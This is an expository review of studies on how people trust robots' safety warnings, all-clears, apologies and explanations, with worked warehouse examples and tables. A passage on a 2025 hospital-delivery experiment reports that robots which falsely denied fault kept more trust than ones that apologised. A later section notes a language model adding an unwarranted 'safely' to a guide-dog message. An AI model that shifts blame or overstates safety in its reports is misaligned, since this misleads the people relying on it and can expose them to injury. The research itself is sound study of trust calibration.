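A trained worker has advantages over the pedestrians in these experiments because she knows the site, sees the same robots every day, and can learn where their sensors fail. She also faces real injury, while the people in Leeds knew that a virtual car could not hurt them. Warehouse vehicles are usually slower than 30 miles per hour, and some stop automatically when a person is in the way. The simulated car had no emergency braking, and Kaleefathullah and colleagues expect such braking to reduce the harm in real traffic. But a robot that announces "path clear" can stop only itself, not a forklift with a human driver.

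Other differences suggest that workers could be more vulnerable. The participants in Leeds only had to watch one car, whereas an order picker has a list to complete and several machines around her, and competing tasks encourage complacency. She may also hear correct messages for months before the first error.

Training might not remove the problem. The experimenters in Leeds gave pedestrians some training by telling them that the light meant the car was yielding. Workplace inductions that explain only what each message means would similarly encourage people to rely on the message without preparing them for mistakes. Holländer and colleagues recommend teaching people that the technology may fail, and *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a proposal by Faas and colleagues to teach pedestrians to detect malfunctions. However, neither training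 nor instructions prevented automation bias in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

Experiencing a failure changed behaviour in Leeds, at least for the rest of the session. An employer could stage a harmless false all-clear during training, for example by having a robot announce "path clear" as a foam vehicle crosses the aisle. This might be more effective than a written instruction at teaching workers to look, but the Leeds result covers only a dozen trials within an hour, and workers would need to stay cautious for months.

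The healthcare study applies less well to warehouses because participants watched a video about a stranger's medication, with no hazard to see and no way to check the schedule. It is most relevant when a robot's records conflict with a worker's memory, for example about whether a delivery is due at a loading bay. The worker may well believe the robot, but unlike the participants, she can go to the bay and check.

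## When do people ignore or check a robot's warnings?

People are more likely to ignore a warning, or to check it before acting, when earlier warnings were false or when the situation looks safe to them. In a 2023 laboratory study, five of 20 people walked across an area of the floor that a display had marked as reserved for a drone. How polite a robot is may also matter, but the evidence comes from one small study.

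If most of a robot's warnings are false, a worker who glances down the aisle before stopping may be judging the robot correctly. Checking a warning therefore doesn't always mean that the worker trusts the robot too little.

### Why so many warnings are false

Designers usually fear a missed hazard more than a needless alarm, so they set the alarm threshold low and accept more false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to it. After many false alarms, people trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

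The rarity of hazards adds to the problem, and experiments tend to hide it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested an aid for spotting mines. The aid was right in 83% of trials at either of two thresholds, and half of the trials contained a mine. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the paper's design:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
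| False alarms in 50 trials without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 trials with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 87% | 79% |
| The same share if only 2% of trials had a mine | 12% | 7% |

Most warnings in the experiment were true. If mines were as rare as vehicles in a quiet aisle, about nine in ten of the same aid's warnings would be false. Even the more accurate warehouse robot in the earlier example was right in only about one warning in four. Participants in alarm experiments therefore often hear more reliable warnings than workers would, so the experiments may understate how many warnings workers come to ignore.

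### What false alarms do to behaviour

False alarms can affect people's behaviour in more ways than misses do. In the 2006 gauge-monitoring experiment, Dixon and colleagues found that misses affected only reliance, while false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance.

That doesn't make a miss the safer error. A false alarm costs a pilot time, but a missed failure could cost the aircraft.

Imperfect warnings can still be much better than none. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false. It also cites police crash data showing that cars with forward-collision warnings crash less often.

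Their own first experiment tested badly timed warnings. Forty-six young drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or the right. When three quick beeps began half a second before the hazard appeared, drivers took an average of 0.08 seconds after its appearance to locate it. When the beeps began as the hazard appeared, drivers took 0.29 seconds. Beeps that came a tenth of a second late still produced faster answers than no beeps. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although it fell by about three percentage points with the earliest beeps. Every clip contained a hazard, so the beeps were never false alarms.

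An earlier warning is also more likely to be false. As *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out, the threat may disappear before it reaches the person. If a warehouse robot announces every forklift that is ten seconds away, many of those forklifts will turn into another aisle first. Giving only two seconds' notice would make the warnings more credible but leave the worker less time to move.

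Song and Wolfe cite an earlier experiment in which visual cues showing a hazard's location helped people find it sooner, but people became far less accurate when the cue was in the wrong place. A robot that says "vehicle on your left" may therefore do more harm when it is wrong than one that only beeps.

### Would graded warnings help?

One response to false alarms is to grade the warnings, so that people can tell a probable or serious hazard from a doubtful or minor one. Grading can make urgent warnings more reliable, but some true warnings may still be labelled as cautions. Suppose a robot gives 100 warnings and 27 are true. A graded version labels 25 of them urgent, of which 18 are true, and the other 75 cautions, of which nine are true.

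| What the worker does | Times she stops | Real hazards she stops for | Real hazards she ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every warning | 100 | 27 | 0 |
| Obeys only urgent warnings | 25 | 18 | 9 |
| Obeys a random quarter of ungraded warnings | 25 | About 7 | About 20 |
| Ignores every warning | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Whether grading a robot's warnings makes a workplace safer depends on how workers responded to warnings before. Grading helps a worker who had started to ignore them, because she can avoid many more hazards without stopping more often. But it can harm a worker who used to obey every warning, if she takes "caution" as permission to carry on.

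*See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a patrolling robot that grades hazards by context. A language model gives each scene a risk score from 0 to 10, based on how severe the hazard is, how soon it could cause harm and who could deal with it. A knife beside someone cooking gets a low score and a calm remark, while the same knife in a public corridor gets a high score, an urgent message, an alarm and an email to the authorities. The alarm sounds only at a score of 5 or more.

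The researchers ran the robot more than 60 times in corridors and a kitchen. Its graded system detected hazards with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for a simpler version that treated every knife as dangerous. People from a university watched both versions in four scenarios. The researchers report 82% trust in the graded system and 85% understanding of its messages, and 78% of participants preferred it to the simpler version.

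These participants only observed and took no protective action. The results show that people liked and understood the messages, but not that they would have acted on them, or acted sooner, as the paper claims. Oza and colleagues also don't report how many people took part or how much they trusted the simpler version. The trust questions came from the Jian scale, which may bias answers upwards.

The alarm followed its rule in every run, but this shows only that the software applied the threshold to its own scores. If the robot wrongly scored a knife in a corridor as 3, the rule meant to reduce false alarms would make it miss a real hazard. All the scenarios were either low or high risk, so the tests provide little evidence about the medium level, where grading is hardest.

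The system also took about 12 seconds to produce each message, and a forklift moving at 2 metres per second would travel 24 metres in that time. It is therefore better suited to warning about a person lying on the floor than about a vehicle coming round a corner.

### Crossing a drone's floor

People may also disregard a message that has never been wrong if it no longer seems to make sense. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues (2023) gave 20 science and engineering students headsets that displayed a coloured grid on a laboratory floor. Red squares belonged to a small flying drone, blue squares to the participant and yellow squares to nobody. The researchers told participants to walk only on blue squares but did not explain why a square had a given colour.

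The students fetched toy bricks from eight bins and built a model while the drone flew from bin to bin. To reach a bin, they selected its label in the headset and waited for a blue path to appear. Half of them moved around the room at the same time as the drone, and the others took turns with it, so it waited at the far end of the room while they walked.

Once each participant had reached bin 4, the researchers turned the path home red for 60 seconds. Five of the 20 participants walked home across the red and yellow squares. Two of the five were sharing the floor with the drone, and three were taking turns with it. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

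Some of those who crossed judged the danger for themselves. One said "I can see that it's safe", and another was confident they could move faster than the drone. A third thought the system had a glitch. Of all 20 participants, nine thought the drone was claiming the space and seven suspected a software problem, but these beliefs did not predict who crossed. Eleven became impatient or assumed a malfunction and tried selecting "Home" to get a path back.

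The drone made the room noisy, but Chang and colleagues varied neither the noise nor the time pressure, so their experiment can't show whether either makes people more likely to break the rules. Waiting does seem to have made people more likely to break them. All but one of the participants who broke the rules did so only when the system left them stuck, and the other participant also broke them on other trips.

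Chang and colleagues describe the crossings as over-trust. They say the five people trusted the drone to keep behaving as it had before, but distrusted the colours on the floor. If so, a person can disregard a safety message because she trusts the robot too much. A simpler explanation is that the red squares would have seemed like a false alarm, because almost the whole floor was red during the trap but people could see that it was empty. The drone was hovering beside a single bin or waiting at the end of the room. One participant complained of having to walk around yellow squares that belonged to nobody.

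Everyone said they felt safe, rating their safety 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings were identical in the two groups, although those who shared the floor with the drone were closer to it on average (3.7 metres, against 4.4). People who thought the drone was more intelligent looked for it less often while they were on the grid. Chang and colleagues see looking less often as a way to reduce workers' mental load, but it could equally be the start of complacency.

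Four participants suggested showing how much longer they had to wait. A countdown would have shown the person at bin 4 that the path would soon return, which none of the colours did. Chang and colleagues recommend, but did not test, warning people when they step off the permitted path and training them in what to do when the system seems stuck.

### A polite robot and an abrupt one

The way a robot delivers a warning may also affect whether people act on it. *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, 2019) describes a preliminary study in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Thirty people solved Sudoku puzzles while a wheeled robot patrolled the rooms. It interrupted them four times to warn that the oven was on, that some power sockets were on, that some were still on, and that a second robot was overheating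 as it charged. The experimenters had told participants they could choose whether to act.

The robot kept a comfortable distance from half of the participants, faced them with its head up and began with "Excuse me?" It passed too close to the others, approached them from behind with its head down and began with "Hey!" The warnings themselves had the same wording. The researchers call the well-mannered robot socially credible.

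Menon, in *An Experiment Demonstrating the Link between Social Credibility and Safety*, gives the share of people who responded to three of the warnings:

| Warning | Robot that followed social norms | Robot that broke them |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Sockets still on | 71% | 31% |
| Second robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

In the University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions*, people who had the norm-breaking robot tended to check the hazard themselves, and some said they were looking to see whether the robot was "right". Between 15% and 20% only looked around and left the hazard as it was, and those who did deal with it took longer on average. People who had the socially credible robot were more likely to accept its warnings, even when these contradicted their own experience. For example, someone who had just turned the sockets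 off might have doubted a warning that some were still on, but the warning was true because the experimenters kept turning them back on remotely.

These results are a trend from a preliminary study, and Holthaus and colleagues say they are not statistically significant. The percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 better than the planned 15 and 15. If the groups were 14 and 16, the largest difference would be 10 of 14 people versus 5 of 16, which gives a p-value of about .07.

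Social credibility also may not have caused the difference. Menon writes that questionnaires clearly showed the polite robot to be more credible, but the 2019 paper reports no significant difference in how people rated the two robots. A robot that spoke from behind people with its head down may just have been harder to hear or easier to ignore.

In later work at Hertfordshire, telling people that a robot was autonomous had no detectable effect on whether they followed its requests. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues asked 33 people to act out a visit to a friend's house, where a Pepper robot would help them feed the cat. They told 16 people that the robot was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it, although a person controlled it every time. Those who believed it was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36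 against 5.16), but ratings of its reliability, ability and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

In one task, the visitor had to choose between a bottle of red liquid and a bottle of clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution". Pepper warned against the red liquid and approved the clear one, despite its label. Thirteen of the 16 people in one group and 11 of the 17 in the other filled the bowl. Fallahi and colleagues don't report which bottle people used, so it is unclear how many believed the robot over the label.

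### Meeting a robot for the first time

A visitor to a warehouse may have to decide whether to obey an unfamiliar robot. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) reports three pilot studies that asked people how they would respond to a robot's requests. In one, 46 people watched videos of TIAGo, a robot with a human-like upper body, and Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. In another, 50 people answered questions online about the same requests, then said what they would do if a specialist, such as a fire marshal, had deployed the robot.

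| Share who said they would comply | Turtlebot video | TIAGo video | Online questions | Online, deployed by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable of a malfunctioning robot | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

The cable request most resembles a workplace safety message, because the robot reports a fault and asks someone to act on it. Its results were also the least consistent, with compliance ranging from 32% to 88%. The two studies used different people and methods, so the table doesn't show why compliance varied.

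Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply with a robot, not whether they trusted it. In the imagined fire, many felt they had no real choice, and one said they had "no idea where else" to go. Others made up a job for the robot, such as checking visitors for security, or compared it to robots they had seen in films. High compliance in an evacuation is therefore weak evidence of trust. The answers were also predictions about imagined situations, and in the study by Nayyar and colleagues, even people's reports of whether they had just followed a robot did not match what they had done.

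In the remaining pilot study, 50 people rated six ways for the robot to support its request. For the fire and the cable, a version that only repeated the instruction got the top rating most often. For the identification check, a version that gave some background did. The differences between requests were not statistically significant, but participants often explained that emergency messages should be short.

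Some of the robot's attempts to reassure people backfired. When it mentioned that a colleague had already handed over an ID card, one person found it "creepy". Another liked the idea of a robot sent by a specialist but said that "the robot could be lying". Participants said they would be more inclined to comply if they had learned beforehand, from a sign or email, that robots worked in the building.

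### Good manners make false warnings believable too

Politeness can make people more likely to believe a robot's false warnings as well as its true ones. In the Hertfordshire house, the oven really was on, but the "overheating" robot displayed made-up sensor readings, and the experimenters had made it hard for people to tell whether the robot was too hot. The polite robot's advantage was 29 percentage points for the oven warning and 23 for the overheating warning. The groups are too small to establish that the two effects are equal, but politeness did not help people tell a good warning from a doubtful one.

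*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) makes a similar claim about attentiveness in its subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". In its experiment, people took turns with a robot in an outdoor search, then solved puzzles for which the robot recommended answers. The researcher had told them that the robot might make mistakes.

For warnings alone, politeness probably does more good than harm. Suppose 27 of every 100 warnings are true, and workers obey 71% of a polite robot's warnings and 31% of an abrupt one's, whether or not they are true. The polite robot would get them to stop for about 11 more real hazards, but also to make about 29 more needless stops. At five seconds each, the extra needless stops would take less than two and a half minutes in total. The advantage might not last, because each needless stop shows the worker another false alarm, and the people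 in the Hertfordshire study heard only four warnings.

If a polite robot also gives all-clears, a worker who has come to believe its warnings may also believe it when it says "path clear". No experiment described here has tested whether politeness makes people more likely to believe all-clears. A false all-clear is far more dangerous than a false warning, although some false warnings are dangerous too, such as an instruction to stay put in a burning building.

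In an ordinary aisle, the worker can protect herself by stopping when the robot warns her and then checking whether the warning is right. If the robot gives an all-clear, she can check that the way is safe before she moves.

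## Does admitting doubt or error correct people's trust?

A robot that explains a failure or apologises often regains some trust, but there is little evidence that this makes people's trust more accurate. In a 2025 delivery experiment, robots that denied a mistake kept more trust than robots that apologised, although the robots failed so often that people would have scored more by never sending them. A robot can also admit doubt before anything goes wrong, for example by saying it can't see behind a shelf. This could help a worker decide when to check, but most of the experiments measured how much people trusted the robot rather than whether they checked it at the right moments.

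### Doubt stated in advance

A robot could attach a confidence level to an all-clear ("path clear, 75% sure") or state a limit ("path clear, but I can't see behind the shelf"). Either would help a worker only if she took more care at doubtful crossings than at others.

A general disclaimer can't have that effect, because it applies equally to every message. In the simulated drone missions described earlier, the robot told participants at the start that it could be wrong, but they still deferred to it in most cases where its random advice contradicted them. Everyone heard the disclaimer, so the missions can't show whether it made people more cautious, but it didn't make them cautious enough.

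*Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (2025), published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a confidence display on a chatbot. Dark blue meant the chatbot was about 75% certain, and light blue meant 25%. The display had no significant effect on people's trust. It may still have worked as intended, by raising trust in the dark blue answers and lowering it in the light blue ones, because those changes could cancel out in the overall score. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how people treated dark blue and light blue answers.

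TNO researchers have also studied stated doubt in a task where the advice is closer to a safety message. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) had civilians and military personnel do an online task resembling a house search, with an artificial agent that gave wrong advice halfway through. They examined how communicating uncertainty and apologising affected the way trust developed. Trust alone is hard to interpret in such a task. If it falls less when the agent has admitted doubt, people may have relied less on the advice because of the doubt, or they may have forgiven an agent that they should have started to check.

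### A confident explanation that was wrong

A robot can also give its reasons before anyone knows whether it is right. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) reports a later TNO experiment in which 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a helicopter drop in time while staying close to the robot and counting barrels that might be bombs. The robot had crossed a river by a bridge in training, but during the mission it left the agreed route before the river came into view.

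For about half of the participants, the robot changed course silently. It told the others, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." In each group, about half then learned that the riverbed was dry and they had arrived two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed had not fully dried, that quicksand blocked the way and that the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Ratings of the silent robot fell when it left the route, but ratings of the robot that explained itself stayed stable and were 1.2 points higher just after the detour. Until the outcome appeared, a false explanation protected trust about as well as a true one (p = .506), and participants had no way to tell them apart.

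After people saw the outcome, those whose mission had succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than those whose mission had failed. On average, people still trusted the robot that explained itself 0.8 points more than the silent one. There was no sign that this advantage was smaller when the mission had failed, even though the robot's explanation had turned out to be wrong.

The silent robot gave no spoken updates, so some of the difference could come from having a voice. Kox and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the voice made no detectable difference during training, when the robot kept to the plan. The updates did not make the mission feel more demanding or reduce the number of barrels people counted correctly.

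Participants had to follow the robot, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have stopped them from checking the river or taking the bridge. The robot also expressed no doubt. Kox and colleagues did not test a message such as "The river may have dried up, but I can't see it from here," which would have given people a reason to be careful. The more transparent healthcare robot gave people grounds for doubt, but this had no clear effect on how many followed it.

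### What a screen can recover after a failure

After a robot visibly fails, information about the failure seems to restore only a small part of the lost trust. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a virtual warehouse with a collaborative robot, an industrial arm designed to work near people. Participants pulled a lever to make the arm fetch a package from a shelf. For each person, the arm worked in two tasks and failed in four.

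In the milder failure, the gripper didn't work. In the more severe one, the arm hit another shelf and knocked it over. A screen beside the arm either gave information about the failure and the next steps or gave none. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 4.04 after the tasks without failures and then fell to these levels:

| | No information | Information on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper doesn't work | 2.79 | 2.93 |
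| Arm knocks over a shelf | 2.35 | 2.76 |

Averaged over both failures, the information recovered about 19% of the lost trust, a statistically significant effect (p < .05). The effect looks larger after the severe failure, but the difference was not significant (p = .24), so the information may have helped equally in both cases. Glawe and colleagues note that some people may not have read the screen carefully, so the effect could be larger when people take the information in.

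The ratings don't show whether anyone behaved more safely. Participants had to start every task with the arm, and after a failure they had to climb a staircase and fetch the package themselves. A worker who has just seen an arm knock over a shelf has good reason to stay away until someone finds the fault. The screen could help her do that without raising her trust in the arm. Only three of the 39 participants worked in production, and people who know such machines might interpret the failure and the message differently.

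### An apology from a robot dog

Apologies seem to improve people's opinion of a robot's manner more than their opinion of its competence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a December 2025 study, tested a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work, fetching foam bricks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. The robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

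| Average trust of 30 participants (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of lost trust recovered | 44% | 38% |

Every failure led to an apology, so the study can't separate the effect of the apology from the effects of a short wait or of answering the same questions again. All participants were from one university, and most were men.

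The counting task is closer to a safety message than the delivery task, because the robot made a claim about something the person had not seen. Some participants said a wrong count was easy to verify with a second check. Others preferred delivery because they could see when it went wrong. A false "path clear" message combines the drawbacks of both tasks, since the worker may not notice the error until it is too late to correct it.

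After the first apology, ratings of the robot's warmth, which covered questions such as whether it was friendly and communicated well, returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence, which had fallen to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s. The robot had by then succeeded once and failed once. The questions asked how often people expected it to behave in a certain way, so a competence rating in the low 50s was a fair summary of its record. Two attempts are too few to establish how reliable the robot was, but the apology raised the rating by about ten points without giving people any new evidence that the robot was better.

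People's willingness to use the robot again depended more on whether it failed repeatedly. After one failed task, 90% said they would give it another chance, but only 63% said so after two. Several participants with negative attitudes to robots said that on a noisy building site they would prefer immediate action to an apology.

### The cost of charm

Expressive behaviour may also change how people react to a robot's errors. The experiment with 50 men and the humanoid robot Pepper, mentioned earlier, appeared in full in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026). Half of the men met an expressive Pepper, and the others met a motionless one that said the same things.

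Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the robot Pepper's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half when it began making errors. Participants chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. They also ranked five paintings, and Pepper criticized their ranking. The researchers measured influence by counting how often people changed their decisions to match Pepper's suggestions. Pepper's reasoning was sound in the first two sessions, and the errors began in the third.

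The accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust after errors. Topoglu and colleagues write in their abstract that expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. But in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, members of the same team (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) say that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. According to Drexel University, the clearest difference was that people who trusted the expressive robot less also followed it less, while trust and behaviour were only loosely linked for the motionless one. This finding came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers did not set out to test. The evidence that expressive robots lose more influence overall is therefore weaker than the headline suggests.

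People were right to follow Pepper less once its reasoning became illogical. As a researcher quoted by George Mason University said, trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized". Pepper never admitted its mistakes, and DT Next reports that the team plans to test whether admitting them or apologising would rebuild trust. People might forgive a robot with a sad face and a human voice more readily for one error but react more harshly to the next. We can't tell from the Pepper experiment or the study of the four-legged robot, because neither compared an apology from an expressive robot with one from a plain machine.

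### Denial, and a robot not worth sending

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, recorded people's choices as well as their trust ratings. Sixteen people each made 60 deliveries of medicine in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, they could send a robot or steer it themselves. A robot that they sent by itself succeeded 75% of the time, and after each failure it gave one of four messages:

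- A short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers.
- A long explanation, such as a smudge on the camera that a staff member had since cleaned.
- An apology, with a promise that it would not happen again.
- A denial that blamed something else, such as wrong information about the room.

The researchers modeled each person's trust as a hidden state, either high or low. They used people's choices to estimate how often each event moved someone between the two. These states broadly matched how much people said they trusted the robot after each delivery.

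The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' estimates. The others are calculated from their model for simple deliveries to a single room, assuming the robot gives the same message after every failure over a long series of deliveries.

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Share of time in high trust | Average points per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
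| Denial | 88% | 0% | 73% | 14.8 |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% | 65% | 15.5 |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% | 59% | 16.0 |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% | 51% | 16.7 |

Denial never moved anyone from low trust to high. It still produces the most trust in the long run, because people who still trusted a robot after it denied a failure and carried on kept trusting it, and successful deliveries restored trust among some of the others. A successful delivery moved people from low trust to high 21% of the time, about twice as often as the most effective message did after a failure.

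The points are in the opposite order from trust, because the message that best preserved trust also did the most to keep people sending the robot, which earned fewer points on average than steering it by hand. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, so people would have scored highest by never sending it. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending. Yet people in the high-trust state sent it on every simple delivery, and those in the low-trust state sent it on about half of them.

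If the robot had succeeded 95% of the time, sending it would have earned 42.5 points on average. Denial would then have earned people the most points, provided they still reacted to each message in the same way. The value of preserving trust depends on the robot's reliability, which none of these messages changed. The apology and the long explanation about the camera both included a promise that the mistake would not happen again, but the success rate stayed at 75%. Each delivery also used a differently named robot, so people could not find out whether a particular robot kept its promise.

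The scoring does not count the effort of steering by hand. Participants received a flat $12 for about an hour, so some may have sent the robot just to finish sooner.

The differences between messages are also uncertain. The estimated rates of sending the robot imply roughly 110 to 240 failures in total, or about 30 to 60 per message if all four were equally common. A gap such as 88% versus 83% could therefore come from a few cases. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four preserved trust better than silence. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but see no ethical problem with a robot truthfully explaining that it did not make the mistake.

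### Why repaired trust may not be calibrated

An apology doesn't change the robot's error rate. In the earlier example of an aisle with occasional hazards, a dirty sensor raised the risk after an all-clear from 0.2% to 1.1%. Suppose this robot says "path clear" and a vehicle nearly hits the worker. If the robot apologises and she starts relying on it again, she faces the same 1.1% risk. If it reports that its scanner was dirty and that someone has cleaned it, she has a good reason to trust it more, but only if the report is true.

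A true denial of fault can also be informative. If a near miss happened because a forklift driver ignored a stop signal, it may be very weak evidence of how well the robot detects vehicles. In each case, the message should change the worker's trust only as far as it gives her accurate information about the robot's future errors.

Repairing trust sometimes brings it closer to a robot's real accuracy, but only by luck. In normal operation, one in 467 all-clears from the robot in that example is false. A worker who encounters the error during her first week may conclude that the robot is wrong far more often. An apology that restores her trust would bring it closer to the robot's real accuracy, but the same apology would also restore her trust in a robot that was wrong one time in ten. The robot in the UC Merced emergencies admitted its wrong turns, and most of the people it directed into danger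 still followed it.

To distinguish repair from calibration, researchers need to know how people respond to correct and false messages separately. In this invented example, a robot has just made an error:

| Message from the robot | Correct all-clears that people follow without checking | False all-clears that people follow without checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| An apology | 80% | 80% |
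| A limit stated whenever its view is blocked | 80% | 30% |

The apology makes people rely on false messages as much as on correct ones, whereas the stated limit makes them rely less on the false ones, which is what Lee and See call resolution. Because most messages are correct, overall trust might be almost the same either way, and a questionnaire at the end of the shift could miss the difference.

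### A message that says when to check

A worker at the corner of an aisle can lean out and look in a couple of seconds, and she should do it whatever the robot says. A robot's statement of doubt is more useful where checking takes longer. For example, a supervisor who uses cameras to confirm all-clears from several robots can't check every one.

The earlier robot gave 9,330 all-clears in 10,000 crossings, and 20 of them were false. Suppose it now adds "I can't see behind the shelf" to 933 of these all-clears. If most of its errors happen when its view is blocked, those 933 might include 15 of the 20 false all-clears. If its errors are unrelated to the blocked view, the 933 would include only about two.

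| What the supervisor checks | Number of checks | False all-clears caught if blocked views cause most errors | False all-clears caught if errors are unrelated to blocked views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every all-clear | 9,330 | 20 | 20 |
| A random half | 4,665 | 10 | 10 |
| A random tenth | 933 | 2 | 2 |
| Only those with a stated limit | 933 | 15 | 2 |

When the robot's stated limits match its real weaknesses, a supervisor who checks only the doubtful all-clears catches more errors than one who checks a random half, with a fifth of the work. If the limits don't match, a supervisor who switches from checking half to checking only the doubtful ones catches two errors instead of ten. Stating limits also makes the other 8,397 all-clears sound more certain. A manufacturer would therefore need to show both how often the robot is right overall and that it makes more errors when it expresses doubt.

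A percentage is harder to use than a stated limit. "Path clear, 99% sure" means a hazard at one crossing in a hundred, which is about five times the risk after an ordinary all-clear in this example, even though it sounds reassuring. With hazards at 2% of crossings, "98% sure" would give the supervisor no more information than silence. If the robot says "I can't see behind the shelf," she knows that a check is worthwhile and where to point the camera.

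The robot can give such a message only if it recognises the problem. Software may be able to detect that a shelf blocks the scanner's view, but a robot that scans only at ankle height cannot detect a load hanging overhead. It could announce "I don't detect overhead loads" at every crossing. This would tell people where to look, but they would hear it so often that they might stop noticing it.

None of the experiments described here tested whether telling people a robot's limits makes them check its false all-clears more often than its correct ones. The closest evidence comes from the 2017 convoy simulation, where supervisors accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the program gave a reason they could compare with what they knew. The study of the four-legged robot recommends adding photographs, confidence scores and times to a robot's reports so that workers can verify the reports. It also suggests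 having the robot ask for human confirmation after two consecutive errors. Kox and colleagues support having a robot ask permission before it departs from a plan. In their mission, such a request would have given people a chance to ask whether the robot could see the river.

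## What changes when a language model writes the messages?

A language model lets a robot describe situations that nobody wrote a message for, but it can make mistakes that the sensors did not. In a 2026 test on construction scenes, one model wrongly reported a hazard in 74% of the scenes where the worker stood well clear of the excavator, and another did so in 100%. In a 2026 study of a robotic guide dog, people who were satisfied with the robot's explanations also trusted it, but the researchers did not measure how often the explanations were right.

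A language model is software that has learned from large amounts of text to compose sentences. A vision-language model can also process images.

### One sentence, several claims

Suppose a warehouse robot plays the recorded words "protective stop active" when its controller triggers a protective stop. The message is false only if the controller, or its link to the speaker, has a fault. The robot has only a few such messages, and an engineer can test each one before the robot leaves the factory.

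With a language model, the same robot might say, "I've stopped for a pallet on your left, and the right side is clear." This could be more useful to the worker, but it makes four claims: that the robot has stopped, that there is a pallet on the left, that the pallet caused the stop, and that the right side is clear. Only the first follows from the state of the controller, and the last is an all-clear. Some of these claims can be wrong while others are right, and engineers can't test every sentence in advance because they don't know what the model will write.

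These errors add to the sensors' errors. In 10,000 crossings, the robot in the earlier example gave 670 warnings, of which 27% were true, and 9,330 all-clears, of which 20 were false. Suppose a language model words the messages and turns one warning in ten into an all-clear by leaving out the hazard. That would add 18 false all-clears, bringing the total to 38. If the model instead invented a hazard in one all-clear in a hundred, it would add about 93 false warnings, and the share of warnings that are true would fall to 24%.

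### A guide dog that explains its route

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* describes a talking guide dog that Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) built from a four-legged robot with a harness handle. A depth camera feeds a program that detects objects and records each one's type, distance and position to the left or right. A route planner supplies the upcoming turns. The system converts this information to text, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, turns it into a phrase that the robot says through a speaker.

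The language model receives text and no images, so it has no information about anything the detector missed. The detector did not recognise walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. The robot also did not account for the space that the person beside it needed, so a path could be clear for the robot but not for the person holding its handle.

The researchers' instructions limited each message to eight words, but two of their three printed examples have nine. One of these ends with "Continue forward safely". The model added "safely" without any measure of safety in its input, which in that version gave the positions of the chairs but no information about the route.

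Twelve people tested the robot in a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person walked two routes with each of three versions and rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations after every walk.

| | Obstacles only | Obstacles and route | Obstacles and route, more often |
|---|---|---|---|
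| Time between messages | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Camera frames used for each message | 1 | 1 | 4 |
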